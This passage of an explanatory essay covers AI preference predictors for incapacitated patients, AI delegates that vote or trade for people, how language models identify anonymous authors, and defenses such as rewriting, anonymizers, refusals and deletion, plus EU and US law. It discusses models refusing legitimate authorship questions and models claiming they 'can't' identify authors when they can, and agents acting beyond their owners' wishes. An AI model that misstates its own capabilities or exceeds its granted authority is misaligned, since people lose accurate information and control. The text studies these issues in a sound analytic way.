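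The personalized predictor, or P4, is meant to answer that objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's emails, posts, health records, past treatment decisions and questionnaire answers. It would also predict how she wanted the decision made, since she might have preferred to leave it to her husband. Its proposers argue that it would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than relatives.

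Using personal data doesn't fully answer the autonomy objection. A model can use a patient's words as statistical clues without following her reasons. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two of the critics, argue that respecting her requires the understanding of her personal reasoning that comes from knowing her. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply that whether a model could understand her reasoning depends on what "understanding" means. More practically, they want the P4 to support relatives, who can compare its prediction with what they know of her.

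Other critics doubt that social media shows people's authentic values. The proposers would give medical records more weight than shopping histories and leave out anything the patient had asked them to exclude, such as decade-old posts. Those exclusions protect only people who thought to ask for them. The nurse's betting messages are recent and sincere, but they would still mislead a model about what she wants for herself.

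By April 2026 nobody had finished and formally tested a full P4. Starke, Jox and others had built a similar prototype using different machine learning methods. It averaged 70.6% accuracy, which they judged at least as good as typical estimates for relatives. A systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* found relatives wrong in about a third of cases, so the improvement may be only a few percentage points, though the figures come from different patients and questions. If 70% of people would refuse a certain treatment, predicting refusal for everyone would be about as accurate as the prototype.

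Earp and colleagues (2026) also cite the 85% result from Park and colleagues' interview study as evidence that models can predict preferences accurately. That figure is normalized, so it is not the share of answers the simulations got right.

Researchers usually can't check a prediction with the patient, who may die or never recover. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases and, where possible, on people who are close to losing capacity. But a healthy person's answer about a feeding tube is a guess about a situation they have never been in.

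The most promising suggestion, which they credit to Ballantyne and Style, is to use a P4 earlier, to draft an advance directive that the patient can edit while still able to. The family would then have a document the patient had approved instead of a prediction. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* also contrasts predicting what patients want with helping them choose.

### Whose views get lost

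In the digital-twin tests, models recovered the average answer much better than they recovered how a particular person differs from it. Delegates with the same weakness would make most of their mistakes about people who disagree with their group, and those mistakes could change a vote.

Suppose a hospital's 1,000 nurses vote on longer shifts. The day nurses favor them by 360 to 240 and the night nurses oppose them by 280 to 120, so the proposal fails by 520 to 480. Now suppose delegates vote on the nurses' behalf, and they correctly judge the views of 95% of the nurses who agree with most of their shift but only 40% of those who don't.

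| Nurses | Number | Delegates voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift, in favor | 360 | 342 |
| Day shift, against | 240 | 144 |
| Night shift, in favor | 120 | 48 |
| Night shift, against | 280 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 548 |

The proposal now passes by 548 to 452, although the delegates are right about 75% of the nurses. Of their 248 mistakes, 216 are about nurses who disagree with most of their shift. If the delegates made the same number of mistakes at random, they would cast about 490 yes votes on average, and the proposal would still fail nearly four times in five.

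Qi and colleagues found errors of this kind in their simulated elections. Claude put men's support for the Democratic candidate 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points too low and women's too high, which made the gap between them about three times its real size. Running the model again didn't help, because it gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made some errors worse. For Native Americans in 2020, the overestimate of Democratic support rose from 12 to 26 points, though the sample included only 89 of them.

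Removing gender from the profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42% without a significant loss of accuracy. But removing race increased the average error across racial groups by about the same proportion, so hiding personal details doesn't always reduce error.

*Generative AI voting* (2024) reports more encouraging results. Voting methods designed to produce fair outcomes were more resilient to AI delegates' errors, and delegates helped most when they stood in for people likely to abstain. Those people would otherwise have no vote counted, so even a mediocre delegate might improve the result. But a fairer voting method may not remove errors that push a whole group in the same direction.

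Delegates for different people may also share values that none of those people chose. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that models' values cluster tightly at the edge of the human range. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), web agents given no values or preferences tended toward frugality and conformity. One person might never notice a slight bias like this in their delegate, but millions of delegates that share it could affect prices or elections.

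### Letting people correct their delegates

Supporters of delegation can reply that the person should have the last word. Few people have time to compare every energy tariff or read every motion at a shareholders' meeting, and a delegate could do this for them and learn from their corrections. A value profile in plain language makes the corrections easier. If the nurse's profile lists betting as something she enjoys, she can write instead that she wants to stop.

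Sorensen and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. The model proposes principles that would explain the nurse's choices, and she decides which she endorses.

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tried something similar with 12 people in Britain. The participants corrected descriptions of themselves, tested the resulting agents on questions about household energy, and revised the descriptions when the answers seemed wrong. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when Fell gave the participants and their agents new questions, the match between their answers ranged from almost complete to almost none. The agents never gave a neutral answer, though the participants sometimes did,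 and the agents resembled one another more than the participants did.

Participants corrected the mistakes they saw and came away trusting the agent on questions they hadn't tested, a process Fell calls an "overtrust engine". Some also changed their minds after reading the agent's answer. One man realized that he objected to other people controlling his appliances, not to automation itself, which looks like useful reflection. Others may just have deferred to a well-phrased answer, and their agreement afterwards doesn't show whether they reflected or deferred. The study was small and used unfamiliar questions, on which people's views are easily swayed.

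People may not notice bad results either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each, then bought and sold belongings for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals, and participants were broadly satisfied. In parallel trials, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model, which sold the same items for $2.68 less on average and paid $2.45 more. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of 28 people who had the stronger model in one trial and the weaker model in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

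One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste perfectly but bought something he presumably didn't need. Asking for his approval would have prevented this, but human review can also make results worse. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games with AI help. The AI's proposals created more total benefit than people's own, but people often changed or ignored them. Full delegation did better because the AI's proposals went through unchanged. Bargaining games can be scored, but when a decision depends on what someone values, a change that looks like a mistake may be correcting the AI's misreading of those values.

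*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) suggests when an agent should ask for approval. In 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, oversight burdened users little at the beginning and end of a task but more when the agent stopped partway to ask. A sensible arrangement would therefore set limits on spending and access in advance, allow a review afterwards, and interrupt the user only for decisions that are expensive or hard to undo.

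Correction works best when people can see the result, recognize a mistake and reverse it. Someone whose model chooses a bad energy tariff may be able to do all three. But a vote cast on someone's behalf usually can't be reversed, and an incapacitated patient can't correct anything. The case for letting a model decide alone is weakest in situations like these, even if its predictions are useful as advice.

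### What a delegate would have to pass

A model acting as a person's delegate should first be able to predict their answers to new questions more accurately than guesses based on group membership, the same standard that applies to any test of inferred beliefs. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) uses a suitable design for moral choices. A model sees 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should get a kidney, then predicts 20 more. The researchers compare its predictions with those of simple programs trained on the same 20 decisions.

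Testing what someone would endorse takes longer. The person should record an answer before seeing the delegate's, then read good arguments on both sides and choose again without knowing which answer came from the delegate. Repeating the question weeks later would help separate a considered view from a passing one. Asking only whether the person is satisfied would reward a delegate for persuading the person to agree with it. The delegate should also be able to abstain, since a firm yes misrepresents someone with mixed feelings.

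Whether a model stays within its authority needs to be tested separately. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) explains that American agency law requires an agent to be loyal, stay within its authority, keep confidences and deal candidly. The benchmark distinguishes offers that a model may accept alone from those that need approval, and in 30% of its situations the simulated client tightens the limits partway through. A model placing bets for the nurse would have to stop as soon as she told it to, however confident it was that she'd want a bet on Saturday.

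Before many people use delegates in the same vote, organizers should also compare the delegates' totals with the real votes of a random sample, group by group. In the hospital example, the delegates were right three times out of four but still reversed the result, which checking only individual accuracy would not have revealed.

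## Tests of protections against inference

Removing names from a text does little to hide its author from current models. For the blind authorship tests, Desai and colleagues removed names, email addresses and biographical notes before any model read the texts. The rate at which models still named the author therefore shows how much identifying information ordinary redaction leaves behind.

### Rewriting a text in another style

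Desai and colleagues also tested a stronger protection, having Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to recognize while keeping the content and meaning. Argon rewrote each text twice, then Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 tried to name the author. The table averages the results for the two rewrites. For journal reviews, it uses a subset of about 700, so the rates for the original reviews differ from those for the full set.

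| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Journal reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

Rewriting cut the number of correct names by more than 60% for the contributed reviews, but by only 10% (Opus 5.5) or 21% (Argon) for papers. A faithful rewrite of a paper has to keep its authors' own problem, method and results. A reviewer writes about someone else's research, so a review may contain fewer clues to its writer once the phrasing is changed. This can't fully explain the difference, because accuracy on journal reviews fell by only about a third. Journal reviewers may work in narrower specialties, where their objections are enough to identify them. The contributed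 reviews also came from just six people, who may not be typical.

Rewriting did little to protect well-known writers. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by people it rated as very familiar, and it still identified an average of 27.5 after rewriting. Fable 5.2, the best model at naming authors, wasn't included in this test, so rewriting may offer less protection than the table suggests.

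Pangram, the AI-text detector, classified the papers as human-written, mixed or AI-written, and Opus 5.5 named an author of 73%, 26% and 10% of them respectively. AI wording probably explains little of this gap, because when Argon rewrote the human and mixed papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy on them fell only from 43% to 40%. Authors who rely heavily on AI may be less well known, or may let it supply ideas as well as sentences.

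Disguising one's writing style can also attract attention. Fable 5.2 recognized prose as AI-written 81% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written the text. An editor who objects to AI-written text might reject a review that its author had a model rewrite only for privacy. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes a similar warning from Wikipedia that readers may be able to detect an attempt to hide one's style.

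Writing less may hide a writer's identity better than rewording. Of the contributed texts, 132 were meta-reviews, the short summaries in which a senior reviewer weighs up the other reviews. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 31% of these, compared with 68% of ordinary reviews. Senior researchers were the easiest to name from their ordinary reviews, so the lower figure probably isn't because meta-reviewers are less well known. Meta-reviews also contain fewer of the writer's own opinions, which may matter as much as their length. A conference could publish only short summaries, and could also ask reviewers not to cite their own papers.

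Writing about a different subject than usual might also help. A commenter on the Techdirt article pointed out that the published examples mostly show experts writing about their specialties, so they are weak evidence about people who use anonymity to write things they would never sign. That objection is fair for many of the examples, but Opus 4.7 also recognized Kelsey Piper from a fantasy novel and Patrick Stevens from an account of a jiu-jitsu move.

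### Removing facts about the writer

Other tools try to stop a model from inferring facts such as age, job or location. Staab and colleagues first measured how well models guess such facts about Reddit users, then used the same ability to protect writers' privacy in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*. *GRASP* (2026) describes their method as alternating between two models. An adversary infers private facts from the text, an anonymizer edits the text to remove the evidence, and the adversary tries again.

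If we applied this to the nurse's message to her friend, the adversary might first infer from "rota", "whilst" and "consultants" that she works in a British hospital. The anonymizer would change these words to "schedule", "while" and "senior staff". The mentions of nights and chickenpox would still let the adversary infer that she works shifts and has a small child. After a few more rounds, the message might read: "Sorry for the slow reply, I've been busy. Work is annoying. Did you finish that book?" This version reveals almost nothing about the nurse, but it also no longer tells her friend that the child is ill.

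Researchers therefore score an anonymizer on how much meaning and fluency it preserves as well as on how many facts it hides. Much of the recent work tries to make fewer or better-chosen edits:

- *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) has the adversary explain which words led to each guess, so that the anonymizer can edit those parts and leave the rest alone.
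- *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for ignoring why a personal detail is in the text. Someone asking whether a drug is safe during pregnancy has to mention the pregnancy.
- *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) argues that no single strategy suits every text, and searches automatically for instructions that suit each kind.

Using a large commercial model to anonymize text creates another privacy problem, because the user must first send it the original. A small model on the user's own computer avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that methods like Staab and colleagues' are prone to "utility collapse" on smaller local models, meaning the rewritten text loses much of its usefulness.

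An anonymizer is also limited by its adversary, because it may leave in clues that the adversary misses. A stronger model may later find those clues in a text that passed the original test, and the author can't take back copies that others have saved.

### When a model declines to answer

Developers can train a model to decline when asked who wrote a text. Of the models that Desai and colleagues tested, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 declined most often, but each declined on under 2% of texts, mostly journal reviews. These refusals include answers that the provider blocked. The two models also sometimes replied that the author was "anonymous", usually because they had too little evidence. Altogether, Fable 5.2 gave no name for 6.9% of texts and Opus 5.5 for 6.0%.

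Only 50 of Fable 5.2's 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. In a follow-up test on 500 journal reviews and 500 Reddit comments, the most common reason for refusing was the harm a wrong name could do. That concern is sensible when the model is guessing, but a whistleblower has more to fear from a correct name, and Fable 5.2's more confident answers were usually correct.

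Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing them, and suggest that developers have models refuse more often. More refusals would also hinder legitimate work, because a historian with an unsigned pamphlet and a forensic examiner with a threatening letter need to ask who wrote a text, just as a stalker might. The model often has only the text, so it can't tell who is asking or whether the author wants to stay hidden. A rule that allowed questions about eighteenth-century essays but not about last month's peer reviews would permit much historical scholarship but little forensic work, which usually concerns recent texts by living people.

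Refusal also leaves the model's ability to identify authors in place and makes it harder to measure, as users of Claude Opus 4.8 found. Someone might paste in their own anonymous post to check whether it is safe, read that the model can't identify authors, and wrongly conclude that no one could trace the post to them. Developers could reduce this danger by training models to say they *won't* answer rather than that they *can't*, and by publishing how well the models identify authors when they do answer.

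### Deleting old posts

Deleting a post doesn't remove what existing models have learned from it. The post helped set those models' weights, and they don't look up the original when they answer. The post's effects are also spread over many weights that other texts helped set, so the developer has no separate entry to erase. Desai and colleagues conclude that writers can do nothing about this knowledge once it is in the weights. They base this on how training works and didn't test deletion experimentally.

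Deletion may still reduce what future models learn, if their developers crawl the web again rather than reuse older copies. It also removes evidence that a search agent could use to match an account to a person. How much deletion helps depends on the threat. The nurse is too obscure for a model to have memorized, so deleting any forum posts that mention her town, specialty and half-marathon could protect her well. Deletion would do almost nothing for a columnist with twenty years of published work.

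### What ChatGPT users want

People may accept an inference and still want to control what happens to it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew inferences from people's exported ChatGPT histories and showed them to 18 regular users. The users rated 215 inferences in all. They chose about half, picking ones that stood out to them, and the tool added others that it scored as especially sensitive.

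The users were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their comfort averaged 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Users were much less comfortable with an intrusive inference when it also surprised them. Comfort averaged 1.7 for the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, and 3.2 for the 12 they found intrusive but expected.

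Of the inferences that made people uncomfortable, 22 were wrong and 15 were right. In one of the wrong ones, the model attributed a detail from a job advertisement to the person who had pasted it in. One of the right ones concerned legal records related to gender identity, which the user found especially sensitive in the current political climate. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes but would probably expose more sensitive facts.

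People's comfort depended heavily on who used the inference. It averaged 3.75 if the chatbot company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act for the person. People wanted to correct false inferences, restrict who could use true ones, and have some expire. One objected that ChatGPT would turn something she had mentioned once into "a large core memory".

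Seeing the messages behind each inference helped people judge whether the tool had misread the context or invented something. But Monteiro and colleagues didn't test whether correcting an inference improves later answers or stops a company from drawing it again. Their tool also produced its own inferences, which may differ from ChatGPT's. Corrections can reduce privacy, since a user who changes "depressed" to "recently bereaved" has told the company something more accurate and perhaps more intimate.

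The participants were Americans, mostly young and very familiar with AI, and all were willing to give their chat histories to a research tool. People who would refuse would probably be less comfortable with the inferences. But the case for such controls doesn't depend on the exact ratings. Monteiro and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to predict what a model could infer from a text and to rewrite the text to prevent it. If people can't foresee an inference, careful writing won't be enough to protect them.

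### The law in Europe and the United States

In the European Union, an inference about an identifiable person generally counts as personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that this covers opinions and assessments, including an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers in an accountancy exam. So if a company records that the nurse is probably anxious, she can ask for a copy. Getting it corrected may be harder, because she would have to show that an opinion is inaccurate.

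Stricter rules apply to data that reveal matters such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, which a company can use only with explicit consent or under another listed exception. In 2022 the court extended these rules to data that reveal such facts indirectly. The case came from Lithuania, where the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company's guess at someone's religion should be protected too. But a partner's name is much stronger evidence than most chats provide, and the ruling didn't settle how uncertain a guess can be and still be protected.

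Under the GDPR, pseudonymous posts are personal data if someone could identify the author by means that people are reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. An AI agent can now sometimes find an author's name for a few dollars, which makes it harder to argue that such posts are anonymous.

The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data wouldn't necessarily be personal even if someone could use them to identify a person (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, objected. So did Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. He warned that the change "would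 significantly narrow the concept of personal data." The member states rejected it in the negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so negotiations on a final text could not begin and the existing definition remained in force.

The member states' position would make other changes that favor AI developers, including letting them train models on sensitive data, subject to new safeguards. In its statement *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb calls the result "massive loopholes for AI".

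The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its federal health privacy rules apply to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so they usually don't cover a chatbot company that infers an illness from someone's questions. California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer, but many states have no comparable law.

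The GDPR mainly restricts organizations. It doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so it may not cover someone who pastes an ex-partner's anonymous post into a chatbot and keeps the answer private.
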